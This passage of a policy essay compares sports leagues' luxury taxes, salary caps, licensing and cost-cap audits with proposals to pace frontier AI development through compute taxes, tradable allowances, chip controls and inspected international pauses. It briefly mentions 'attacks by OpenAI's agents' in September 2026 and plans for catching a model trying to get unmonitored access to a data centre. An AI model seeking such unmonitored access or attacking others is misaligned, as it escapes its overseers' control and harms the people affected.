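The tax on all spending halves what everyone spends without changing the odds. Under the threshold tax, the rich club spends four times the threshold and pays the tax, much as the Dodgers do. Only the cap brings the club's spending down to £10 million. A tax on all spending would need a rate of more than 500 per cent to do the same. The rich club would much prefer the threshold tax to the cap, because its expected profit is £170 million under the tax and £110 million under the cap.

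Who gets the money also matters. *The Effect of Luxury Taxes on Competitive Balance, Club Profits, and Social Welfare in Sports Leagues* (Dietl, Lang and Werner, 2010) found that a luxury tax makes a league more even but raises its total wage bill. In the paper's model, large clubs' profits rise with the tax rate, while small clubs' profits rise only if the rate isn't too high. Overall welfare improves, partly because fans enjoy a closer league.

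A simple case shows how a tax on wages can raise the total wage bill. In the earlier example, winning was worth £120 million to the leader and £60 million to the follower. Without a tax, the leader spends £26.7 million and the follower £13.3 million. If the league taxes the leader's spending at 25 per cent and uses the money to pay 29 per cent of the follower's costs, the leader cuts back to £23.9 million, but the follower increases its spending to £20.9 million. The total rises from £40 million to almost £45 million.

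A compute tax that paid for grants to smaller AI developers could speed up the race in the same way.

### Basketball's limits on transactions

Even a much steeper tax didn't deter the richest owners in the National Basketball Association (NBA). The Golden State Warriors won the 2022 title with a payroll of about $176 million, and paid roughly $170 million in tax on top of it.

In 2023 the league and its players agreed on penalties that a club can't avoid by paying. They tightened the restrictions on clubs above a line called the first apron and added a higher line, the second apron. In 2025–26 the tax started at $187.9 million, the first apron at $195.9 million and the second at $207.8 million.

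A club above the second apron can't combine several players' salaries to trade for one expensive player, put cash into a trade, or use the exception that lets other clubs over the salary cap sign a mid-priced free agent. It also can't trade its first-round pick in the draft seven years away. If it is above the second apron again in two of the next four seasons, that pick moves to the end of the round.

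Clubs took these limits seriously. Boston won the title in 2024 and was heading for a combined payroll and tax bill of around $500 million in 2025–26. In the summer of 2025 it traded away two important players, Jrue Holiday and Kristaps Porziņģis, which brought it below the second apron. The tax bill alone might have prompted the trades. But only one club, Cleveland, started that season above the second apron, down from three at the end of the previous season. It is harder to say whether the aprons made the league more even. Seven different clubs won the title from 2019 to 2025, but that run began four years before the new rules.

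An AI regulator could borrow this idea. A developer whose research compute exceeded a set threshold might be barred from using models less than nine months old in its research, or from buying smaller AI companies. Those penalties would matter even to a developer with unlimited money.

### The baseball owners' demand for a cap

Baseball's owners want to go further than the NBA and replace the tax with a hard cap. They locked the players out two minutes after the labor agreement expired on 1 December 2026. The stoppage, the sport's tenth, threatens opening day on 24 March and possibly the whole season, according to *MLB officially locks out players; labor fight risks 2027 season* (Brandt and Blum, 2026).

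The owners propose a cap of $258.2 million and a floor of $180.2 million in 2028. No new talks were scheduled as of 4 December, according to Inquisitr's *MLB takes $258.2 million salary cap pitch to fans as lockout begins* (2026). The union calls a cap a non-starter, and the league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, has said he can't imagine the owners approving a deal without one. Brandt and Blum expect no significant movement on money before mid-February.

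Manfred argues that clubs in smaller cities are at a profound disadvantage. The union's head, Bruce Meyer, replies that owners want a cap because it would raise their profits and the value of their clubs. A cap had much the same effect on the finances of Formula 1 teams. The last World Series also helped Meyer's case, as it was the first since 1991 between two clubs with payrolls in the bottom half of the league. But one season proves little, and both explanations could be true.

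Gonzalez (2026) reported in *MLB offers higher minimum salaries while union eyes local media revenue sharing* that the union has offered a different remedy, agreeing that all 30 clubs should share local broadcasting income equally. This would reduce the rich clubs' advantage without limiting what clubs may pay players.

The owners delayed the proposed start of the cap to 2028 because clubs had already committed too much money for 2027 to cut their spending in time, according to the Associated Press' *MLB proposes delaying salary cap implementation to 2028 in talks with players* (2026). Seven clubs began the 2026 season with taxable payrolls above $258.2 million. AI developers have signed multiyear compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a hard cap on their spending would need a similar delay or a way out of the contracts. A tax could start immediately, but developers that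 have to pay for the chips anyway will probably use them, so at first the tax would mostly raise money.

### Taxing compute

The economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research, as Gan notes in the companion paper on compute allocation. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $90 billion a year on compute. A 10 per cent tax on that spending would raise $9 billion a year.

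While chips are scarce, though, the tax might not slow developers down, just as a spending limit might at first mostly lower chip prices. Suppose chip factories can make ten million chips a year and developers will buy all of them at $30,000 each. If the government adds a tax of $10,000 per chip, developers still won't pay more than $30,000 including the tax, so the seller has to accept $20,000. As long as that covers the cost of making a chip, the factories keep making ten million and developers keep buying them. The tax comes out of the chip maker's profit, and the race slows only if the government uses the revenue to buy some of those chips for safety researchers, or if lower profits eventually lead to fewer factories.

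A proportional tax would also raise the least revenue early in Gan's takeoff, when safety research does the most good, because revenue would grow with the developers' compute. A government could solve this by borrowing against later revenue.

A tax could apply to all compute or only to capability research. A tax on all compute falls partly on customers. In Gan's main scenario, where capability research takes half of all compute, it is better to take compute for safety from customers than from research, provided that the research chips can serve customers as soon as the takeoff ends. If research takes more than about 64 per cent, it is better to take the compute from research. The developer that spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on uses other than paying customers may be above that level, in which case a tax on research alone would be the better design.

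Making compute more expensive can also reduce safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if performance increases faster with compute than safety does. Suppose that doubling compute doubles performance but raises safety by only 41 per cent. A price rise that halves everyone's compute then halves performance but cuts safety by 29 per cent, so the models are weaker but safer for their level of performance. If safety increases faster with compute, the same price rise makes models less safe for their level of performance. Nobody has good measurements of which is true. Exempting safety research from the tax would help, but developers would then try to label as much work as possible as safety research.

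Other taxes on AI have different aims. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce pollution. An H100 with its share of the cooling and other equipment draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the tax would add about 7 cents an hour to a chip that rents for $2 or more, which would barely affect the race. The paper also mentions a tax on the text that AI companies sell to users, which would make serving customers less profitable but would not affect research.

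Another option in their survey is a deposit that a developer would pay before releasing a model and get back with interest if the model caused no safety problems for a set period. This might work well for ordinary harms, but losing a deposit would matter little to a company whose model had caused a catastrophe.

### Tradable allowances

Bornstein and Bedi themselves propose a market in allowances, like those several governments use for carbon emissions. A public body would give AI companies free allowances to use electricity for computing. Efficient companies could sell allowances they didn't need, and companies that used more electricity than their allowances covered would face heavy penalties. The allowances would be free because companies might otherwise move to countries that didn't charge for them.

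The paper includes a proof that companies would do less computing under this system. Each extra operation benefits a company less than the one before and costs it *a*. If the operation also uses up an allowance that the company could sell for *b*, the cost rises to *a + b*, and the best amount of computing falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly the benefit shrinks. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computing itself, the company does 29 per cent less. But the proof takes the price of an allowance as given, and in a real market allowances are worth something only if they are scarce.

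Under the proposed formula, each company's allowances would equal its recent computing multiplied by a benchmark for electricity use per operation and an adjustment factor. A company that did twice as much computing would get about twice as many allowances. The total would therefore grow with the industry, so allowances might not be scarce.

The allowances would also cover only inference for customers. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they think limiting it would harm research. That suits their goals of cutting emissions and helping smaller companies, but it is backwards for pacing, because a developer short of allowances could serve fewer customers and use the spare chips for capability research.

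A version designed for pacing would issue a fixed number of chip-hours for capability research and let developers trade them. Suppose the league in the example with one rich club gives each club the right to spend £10 million and lets clubs sell those rights. If all three take the market price as given, the rich club buys enough rights to spend £23.3 million, and the other two keep rights to £3.3 million each. Total spending stays at £30 million, as under the cap, but the rich club's chance of winning goes back up to 78 per cent.

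The NHL permits something close to this. When a club trades a player, it can keep paying up to half of his salary, and that half continues to count against its own cap. Clubs with spare cap room effectively sell it to contenders for draft picks. For AI, such trading would be a good idea if the danger came from the total amount of research, and a bad one if it came mainly from whichever developer was furthest ahead.

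### When a price is safer than a ceiling

A regulator that taxes compute knows what it will cost but not how much developers will use, while one that sets a ceiling knows the most they may use but not what the limit will cost them. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two. A tax is usually better if the harm grows steadily with each extra unit, because a mistake about the right amount then does only moderate damage, but a ceiling is better if the harm rises steeply beyond some point.

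In the contest example, a regulator that thinks winning is worth £90 million to each of three rivals sets a 100 per cent tax and expects each to spend £10 million. If winning is actually worth £360 million to each, they each spend £40 million, whereas a £10 million ceiling would have kept them to £10 million. AI developers probably don't know how much automating AI research first would be worth to them, and their estimates could rise quickly as they got closer. Gan also cites work in which Guerreiro and colleagues found that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the danger. The developer least worried about a catastrophe has the most reason to pay the tax and carry on.

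Growth would also weaken the effect of a tax. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising fourfold a year, so a tax that halved it would set the company back by only six months.

A tax on compute still has advantages over a ceiling while the danger is modest. Under a tax, a developer saves money on every chip-hour it doesn't use, whereas a ceiling gives a developer already below it no reason to use less. A tax also does less damage if the regulator has misjudged the risk, because a developer with a very valuable use for compute can still pay for it. And it raises money that can fund safety research.

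The advantages of a tax over a ban matter less as AI gets closer to automating its own research, because one developer's decision to pay the tax and go ahead could then endanger everyone. A sensible design would tax research compute above a low threshold and set a hard ceiling at a higher one. The tax would influence most developers most of the time, and the ceiling would stop a developer that, like the Dodgers, paid the tax and kept spending.

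## Controlling who may compete

A cap or a tax usually takes effect after a competitor has spent the money. Baseball, for example, sends out its tax bills after the season ends. Under licensing, a league examines each competitor's plans before the season and keeps out those that fail its conditions. Licensing would suit AI better, because a fine could not undo a catastrophe.

### Licences in Germany and France

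Every spring, all 36 clubs in Germany's top two football divisions send the German Football League audited accounts and a forecast for the coming season. The league checks whether each club will have enough cash to finish that season. A club that falls short gets a deadline to find more money. MSV Duisburg couldn't satisfy the league in 2013, so it lost its place in the second division and started the next season in the third.

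The check is better at finding clubs that are about to run out of cash than clubs in slow decline. Borussia Dortmund got its licence every year while it borrowed heavily and sold its stadium, and it still came close to bankruptcy in 2005.

French football's financial watchdog, the DNCG, can limit a club's wage bill, stop it from buying players or relegate it. In June 2025 it relegated Lyon, seven times champions of France. Lyon's owner, John Textor, gave up running the club, shareholders promised more money, and about two weeks later an appeal panel overturned the relegation. Bordeaux, another former champion, found no rescuer in 2024, became insolvent and dropped to the fourth division.

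The threat of exclusion can bring in money very quickly, but carrying it out can wreck a club. A government that shut down a frontier developer would also cut off all the developer's customers, so it would have good reason to hesitate, and the developer would know that.

### La Liga's advance limits

Since 2013, La Liga, which runs Spain's top two divisions, has set each club's squad spending limit in advance. The limit is the income La Liga expects the club to earn, minus the club's other costs and debt repayments. A club with €300 million of expected income, €100 million of other costs and €20 million of debt repayments could spend €180 million on its squad.

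The league enforces the limit by controlling registration. A player can't play until the league registers him, and it refuses if his pay would take the club over its limit. That is why Lionel Messi left Barcelona in 2021, although he and the club had agreed on a new contract.

By March 2022 Barcelona's limit was minus €144 million, because its losses and debts had more than used up the money available for players. That summer the club sold a quarter of its La Liga television income for the next 25 years and almost half of its media production business. The league counted the proceeds as income and raised the limit to €656 million. Some buyers of the media business later failed to pay, and by September 2023 the limit had fallen to €270 million.

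Barcelona had brought forward decades of income to spend on one squad. A compute limit that let developers borrow from later years' allowances would encourage them to do the same. The damage would be harder to repair, because nobody could take back the progress a developer had made with borrowed compute.

Barcelona's next dispute showed that a league's control over registration depends on who can overrule it. In August 2024 the club signed the midfielder Dani Olmo for about €55 million. A rule that let it reuse part of an injured teammate's pay gave it room under its limit to register him, but only until the end of December. To make room for the rest of the season, it sold the future use of VIP boxes in its rebuilt stadium for €100 million. The league said the club had not met the conditions by the deadline, and in January 2025 the league and the Spanish football federation refused to register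 Olmo and another player, Pau Víctor. A few days later the National Sports Council, a government body, let both men play while it considered Barcelona's appeal.

In April the council ruled for Barcelona because the committee that had refused the players lacked the authority to do so. It did not rule on whether the club could afford them. The day before, the league had announced that Barcelona's latest accounts did not show the income from the boxes, and had cut the club's limit again, but Olmo kept playing.

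The league may have been right about the money, but it lost because the wrong committee made the decision. An AI developer refused permission to train a model would probably challenge the regulator's authority in the same way. The Spanish appeal took almost three months, long enough to complete a large training run if the developer could keep training during the appeal.

### England's state regulator

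In England, the state itself will license clubs. The failed European Super League of 2021 led the government to commission a review of football, according to Mondaq's *Football Governance Act becomes law in historic moment for English football*. The review resulted in a law that set up the Independent Football Regulator (IFR).

From the 2027–28 season, the *Football Governance Act 2025* will require all 116 clubs in the top five men's divisions to have a licence to field a team. Clubs can apply for provisional licences between 2 November 2026 and 26 February 2027, and the regulator aims to decide by the end of May, according to *The IFR licensing regime* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Provisional licences last up to three years. Lewis Silkin says clubs could get full licences from June 2028 at the earliest, but Gallagher's *Football regulator proposes reserves of more than £10m for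 some clubs* (2026) reports that the regulator is due to issue the first ones in 2030.

English clubs lost £1.7 billion on revenue of £9 billion in 2025–26, and 94 per cent of them made a loss, according to the IFR's *State of the Game*. More than a quarter could not survive a month without their owners' funding. Seventeen would lose money even if they paid their players nothing, so a wage limit alone could not have made them profitable.

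The regulator requires clubs to submit financial plans and show how they would cope with a 10 per cent fall in income, with relegation, and with the loss of their main source of outside funding. Clubs can't count players as ready cash, because players are hard to sell outside the transfer window. A club that spends much more on transfers than it planned must tell its supervisor at the regulator and may have to submit a new plan. Unlike La Liga, the regulator doesn't calculate a spending limit for every club or approve individual signings.

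If a plan looks too risky, the regulator can limit the club's debt or total spending, or make it hold more cash. In November 2026 it proposed that every club below the Premier League keep at least a month's wages in reserve. Medium-risk clubs would also have to keep enough to cover two months of operating losses, and high-risk clubs five months. Gallagher reports that this could exceed £10 million for some of the clubs with the biggest losses. Since May 2026, the regulator has also had to approve new owners and senior officers before they take over, as Mondaq's *The Football Governance Act 2025* explains.

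The regulator is supposed to use these powers patiently. Before it limits a club's spending, it normally has to hear from the club and its league, and the league can offer to deal with the problem itself. It can revoke a provisional licence for failing the financial tests only if the club has persistently failed to take reasonable steps and has no reasonable prospect of passing. Even then, the club may finish the season. Lewis Silkin describes refusing a licence as a last resort. A football regulator can wait this long because a club that overspends for another six months mostly harms itself, but an AI regulator might have to act within days.

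Licensing is fairly cheap. The regulator plans to employ 100 people and collect £20.3 million a year from clubs, including £1 million for lawsuits (Gallagher, 2026, *Premier League clubs face bulk of £20.3m regulator bill*). Most clubs would pay about 0.1 per cent of their revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI spend roughly $90 billion a year on compute, and 0.1 per cent of that would be about $90 million, enough to hire several hundred well-paid inspectors.

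*Can English football afford to become financially sustainable?* (Gallagher, 2026) suggests that stricter control could discourage the investment and ambition that made English football so popular. As a state body, the English regulator also can't entirely escape political pressure. Its chair, David Kogan, has promised to resign if ministers interfere (Gallagher, 2026, *Kogan pledges independence as City ownership scrutiny looms*). His resignation would draw attention to the interference but would not undo it. Nobody yet knows whether the regulator would bar a famous club from competing.

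### Why competitors accept a league's rules

A league can impose conditions if its members have nowhere better to go. Formula 1 teams tested this in 2009. Max Mosley, the FIA's president, planned to offer them a cap of £40 million for the following season. The cap was optional, but teams that accepted it would get more freedom in designing their cars, so the others feared being at a disadvantage. Ferrari asked a French court to block the plan and lost. In June eight of the ten teams announced that they would start their own championship. Within a week the FIA dropped the cap, and Mosley agreed not to seek another term.

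The FIA could exclude the eight teams, but it could hardly have run an attractive championship with the other two. Three new teams had entered for 2010 while the cap was still on offer. After the FIA dropped the cap, they had to race against much richer rivals, and all three had closed by early 2017.

The teams promised to cut costs themselves in return for the FIA dropping the cap. Their Resource Restriction Agreement limited how many people they employed and how much they spent on outside suppliers. It was a private contract, and the teams could not keep a rival out of the championship for breaking it. Red Bull was winning, and competitors suspected it of overspending, which it denied. Teams also disagreed about whether to include engines, an important question for those that built their own. Ferrari and Red Bull left the teams' association in December 2011, and the association broke up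 in 2014. That year the FIA also abandoned plans for another cap after the biggest teams opposed it.

Teams finally agreed in 2019 to a compulsory cap of $175 million from 2021. When the pandemic stopped racing in 2020, they lowered the cap to $145 million before it took effect. The shared crisis had made them more willing to restrain themselves, much as the attacks by OpenAI's agents seem to have done for AI companies in September 2026. Unlike in 2009, the teams' promise came with audited accounts and official penalties.

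The Super League failed much faster than the Formula 1 teams' revolt succeeded. On 18 April 2021 twelve of Europe's richest clubs announced a competition in which the founders would have permanent places. All six English clubs had withdrawn within about two days. Supporters protested, the British government threatened to legislate, and football's authorities threatened to ban the clubs from other competitions and their players from national teams. (The European Court of Justice later found that UEFA's rules on approving rival competitions were unlawful.)

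The outcomes differed partly because the football clubs planned to stay in their national leagues at weekends and play each other midweek, so those leagues could still punish them. The Formula 1 teams were prepared to leave and take nearly the whole sport with them.

England has since made it much harder for clubs to leave. Section 45 of the *Football Governance Act 2025* lets the regulator ban clubs from joining a competition, even one played entirely abroad. The regulator must first consider whether entry is based on merit and whether the competition would harm other English clubs, and must find out what supporters think. The ban also applies to any club regulated in the previous ten years. The government's *Impact assessment* explains that this stops clubs from escaping the rules by leaving the English leagues for a prohibited breakaway.

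### What could serve as the gate for AI

An AI developer can't lose its place in a league, but a regulator might be able to restrict its access to chips, cloud services or customers, or require it to hold a government licence.

Restricting new chips would probably be the strongest measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let companies build up large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Few companies could get around this, because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three firms worldwide. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

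A developer barred from buying chips would keep the ones it already had, but it would soon fall behind its rivals. If their compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model of the race, a developer that started level with them and bought no chips for a year would end the year with a quarter of their compute. Belfield notes that better algorithms would weaken the case for such controls, which might therefore work well for a few years and then gradually fail.

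Cloud companies could act faster, because they can cut off a customer within hours. A cutoff would seriously affect Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, but would barely affect Google, which owns its data centres. Google also both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, so it would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether Anthropic may train a model, as Real Madrid would in deciding whether Barcelona may register a player.

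Restricting access to customers is a weaker control. If Europe kept a model off its market, the developer would lose a lot of money but could still use the model for its own research, which is the use that speeds up the race.

Only governments can make these controls binding on everyone in their territory. The White House accord is voluntary and uses none of them. Nvidia and most of the frontier developers are based in the United States, so a single American licensing law could cover much of the industry.

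Belfield outlines how such a law might grow out of simple reporting. Developers would first tell the government about large training runs in advance. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they might need approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do. Release of the finished model would then depend on independent tests. When Belfield wrote this, a presidential order already required American companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

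### Amodei's aviation model

In June 2026, three months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier AI be regulated much like aircraft. An outside body, either a government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government, would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only the four dangers, and the law would include safeguards against political favouritism.

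Those safeguards would be important, because a government that can block a company's only product can ask for favours in return. But the proposal checks finished models, which is too late to control a race because the developer has already used the compute. Two of the four dangers, loss of control and automated research, can arise inside the company before any customer sees the model. To deal with them, the law would have to count internal use as release. Amodei expects that stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to look less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material.

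Aircraft regulators also have a far stricter standard than anyone could apply to AI today. The AI Futures Project notes that American rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The project's own example of a risk limit for an AI company is roughly one in a hundred per month, and it warns that even this could be extremely hard to achieve.

### What existing laws can stop

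The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand that they restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to start a training run, and a company that withdraws a model from Europe can still use it in a laboratory in California.

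California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has stricter requirements for those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, about what Anthropic took in every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The law does not let officials forbid a training run or a release because it is dangerous.

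New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar requirements. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out that prohibition. Amodei describes both state laws as transparency measures, which Anthropic supported while it was still unclear what form the dangers would take.

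Europe therefore has a limited power to stop sales, and the two American states mostly have a right to information. Neither is close to La Liga's power to refuse a player before he plays.

A law that worked more like a football licence would make each developer submit a yearly compute plan, including the amount for capability research, and get the regulator's approval before adding more chips. As in England, the regulator would not need to judge every experiment. It could also ask for stress tests. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or if they catch a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. A company without a convincing answer would have to wait to add chips.

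### If China does not join

An American licence would not bind Chinese developers. Critics argue that these developers would keep going while American companies waited for permission, and that the world could end up with equally dangerous AI under China's control.

The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have less to copy or steal. China might also decide to slow down for its own safety. If it did not, and came close to taking the lead, American companies could speed up again. The group adds that American companies are far from secure against foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China the best models soon after Americans had built them. A pause used to improve security could even lengthen the American lead.

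This is a good argument for a short slowdown. But the slowdown would require the government to know how far China has got, including in secret, and to lift the limit in time. Any lead the United States used up this way would not be available for a later slowdown.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how much time the lead provides when a follower is six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and also closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. At the start, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning from the leader. Gan calculated that figure from the AI Futures Project's own estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, so it isn't independent evidence for the group's position.

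Halving the learning rate, perhaps through better security, would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip export restrictions might, would lengthen it to only 13.3 months. In this model, protecting research from theft delays the follower more than restricting chip exports does.

A racing rival also changes which domestic limits work. Earlier, Gan found that American developers with no foreign competitor would do best to put 0.06 per cent of their compute into capability research. At that share, a racing follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. They would need to put in at least 0.85 per cent to stay ahead until the end of the takeoff.

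If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe in either is 80 per cent. The AI Futures Project's floors for customers and safety research, which leave 5 per cent for capability research, reduce it to 41 per cent. The group's alternative, a delay before developers may use new models for research, raises the chance to 87 per cent, and a ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97 per cent. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. A design that makes a country safer on its own can therefore increase the danger when two countries are racing.

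### How long an agreement could hold

An agreement between the two countries would remove much of this problem. In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent. However, that figure assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff, for example because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the other country remains dangerous until it also completes the takeoff, the chance is 79 per cent.

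Each country would also be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each outcome a value to a country: 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other does catch it in time, both go back to racing. With a probability q of getting caught, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q

This equals 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when q is 32 per cent. If the chance of detection is any higher, cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement.

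Inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, so their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32 per cent when m × w is 0.383. But inspections reduce the agreement's value to each country by 27 × m, and without them the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months, to have a 32 per cent chance of finding the programme.

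Inspectors have 12 months to detect a secret programme that starts at the beginning of the pause, because that is how long the follower needs to catch up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later can use more of them and catches up sooner. It takes 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. After month 18.9, inspectors would have less than 6.9 months, and inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth to either side.

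| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |

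The last row shows that waiting to negotiate until China has caught up in chips would make an agreement harder to start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so an agreement would need about 2.7 times as much inspection from the start. The agreement could begin if inspection cost half the original amount.

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of inspections without evidence, and other reasonable choices give very different dates, so the 18.9 months isn't a forecast. If the values reflect the model's own 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If that chance is 25 per cent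 instead, each country gains so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

The model also assumes that a country has lost once its rival overtakes it, even briefly. In Gan's example, a leader that waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated would fall behind but still finish the takeoff first. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. However, with inspections just good enough to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

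The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, far beyond any date in the table. Cheaper inspections would help, but the most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips, because the time available to catch a cheat shrinks only while compute grows. Limiting only the share of compute used for research would not be enough between rival countries, because a government could secretly switch customers' chips to research. A long agreement would probably have to limit total compute as well.

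## Checking the accounts and finding evasion

A spending limit depends on someone finding out what competitors really spent. Sports leagues now check accounts closely, but they learned of some of the worst cheating only because an insider talked or a journalist investigated.

### One year's accounts in Formula 1

Formula 1's cost cap covers a calendar year, and teams' accounts are normally due at the end of the following March. Under the FIA's regulations, each team submits a list of the companies that did its racing work, their costs, signed declarations, and a report from the audit firm that signs the team's ordinary accounts. It also files an interim report, which doesn't need the audit firm's assessment.

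The list of companies is needed because an owner may spread a team's work over several businesses. Those that must report together form the reporting group. If the team paid less than 98 per cent of its racing costs, it must add the sister company that paid the most, then the next, until the group covers at least 98 per cent. For example, if the team paid 90 per cent, an engineering company 6 per cent and a design company 3 per cent, all three must report, because the first two cover only 96 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent still counts towards the cap, but the team adds it separately. A similar test would suit Google and SpaceX, which develop AI inside much larger groups.

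The team principal, chief executive, finance chief, technical director and the team's ultimate owner must each declare that the figures are complete and accurate. They may not sign if they ought to know that a declaration is false. The team is liable for its employees' breaches even if its managers knew nothing about them.

The FIA's Cost Cap Administration then reviews the figures. It can examine five years of records, including employees' emails. It can also bring in its own auditors and compare teams' accounts to find anomalies. It can check a team during the season, mainly to help the team avoid a breach. Rival teams can file complaints. The FIA's general regulations, *Section A* (2026), also provide for immunity, which can give someone involved in a breach a reason to report it.

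For a small overspend or a reporting mistake, the administration can offer a settlement. The team has to admit the breach, confirm that it has disclosed everything, accept the penalty, pay the costs of the investigation and give up its right to appeal. The FIA publishes a summary. Larger overspends go to a panel of independent judges.

The FIA announced the results of its cost cap review for 2025 on 25 November 2026. Williams had overspent and broken a procedural rule, while Alpine had broken only a procedural rule (Persad, *FIA confirms Williams and Alpine cost cap breaches following 2025 review*, 2026). Williams was £627,000 over, which is less than 1 per cent of the cap (TheJudge13, *Williams & Alpine hit with FIA penalty*, 2026). An audit also found Red Bull's breach in 2021.

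The FIA can detect a very small overspend, but only slowly. It announced the 2025 results almost eight months after the filing deadline and almost eleven months after the year ended. In Gan's formula for the AI takeoff, a 15 per cent ceiling on capability research gains 7.4 months in total. If audits were as slow as Formula 1's, a developer could break the ceiling and finish the takeoff before anyone announced the breach.

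### Fair market value

Auditors also have to check whether the prices in the accounts reflect fair market value, the price that informed, willing and unrelated parties would agree on. Formula 1 applies this standard to related-party purchases to stop teams from understating their costs. Football clubs have an incentive to overstate their income instead, so football's rules count a related sponsor's payments only up to their fair value.

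The Premier League tightened its checks in December 2021, two months after the Saudi state fund bought Newcastle United. Clubs have to submit deals with companies linked to their owners, and the league compares them with similar deals elsewhere. In 2023 Newcastle replaced a shirt sponsor that reportedly paid £6.5 million a year with Sela, which belongs to the same Saudi fund and reportedly paid £25 million. The league allowed the deal. Newcastle had just qualified for the Champions League, which made its shirt sponsorship more valuable, but nobody can say exactly how much more.

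Valuers can disagree widely about what a deal is worth. When UEFA investigated Paris Saint-Germain in 2017 and 2018, the club's accounts included about €100 million a year from Qatar's tourism authority. One valuer reportedly put the deal at less than €5 million, while another came much closer to the club's figure. The investigation ended without a penalty.

Compute should be easier to value, because many companies rent out the same standard chips by the hour. Multi-year contracts and contracts for chips that only Google makes would be harder to value. A limit on chip-hours instead of dollars would avoid the problem, since an hour on a given chip counts the same whatever the developer paid for it. But auditors would still have to find all the chips.

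### Payments through outsiders

The most direct way around a salary cap is to have someone else pay the player.

Saracens, a London rugby club, won the English title in 2018 and 2019. Its owner, Nigel Wray, had set up companies with some of the best players and put money into them, mostly to invest in property. The Daily Mail reported on the companies in March 2019. Wray said they were genuine investments, but an independent panel decided that some of the money was really pay, and that the club should have disclosed it. On that basis Saracens had exceeded the salary cap by about £2.1 million over three seasons. The panel fined the club £5.4 million and deducted 35 points. The league relegated Saracens in January 2020, after the club couldn't show that it was complying in the current season either.

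The league had been checking clubs' pay every year, but it relied on what the clubs declared. After a review by Lord Myners, a former government minister, the league gave its investigators more access to the records of clubs and players.

The Los Angeles Clippers used their business partners instead. In September 2025 the podcast *Pablo Torre Finds Out* revealed that Kawhi Leonard, the club's star, had a four-year, $28 million endorsement contract with Aspiration, a sponsor of the club that had since gone bankrupt. He had apparently done nothing for the money. The NBA hired the law firm Wachtell Lipton to investigate. The firm's *Summary Report of Independent Investigators Concerning the LA Clippers and Kawhi Leonard* (2026) draws on interviews with 60 people and on more than 200,000 pages of documents.

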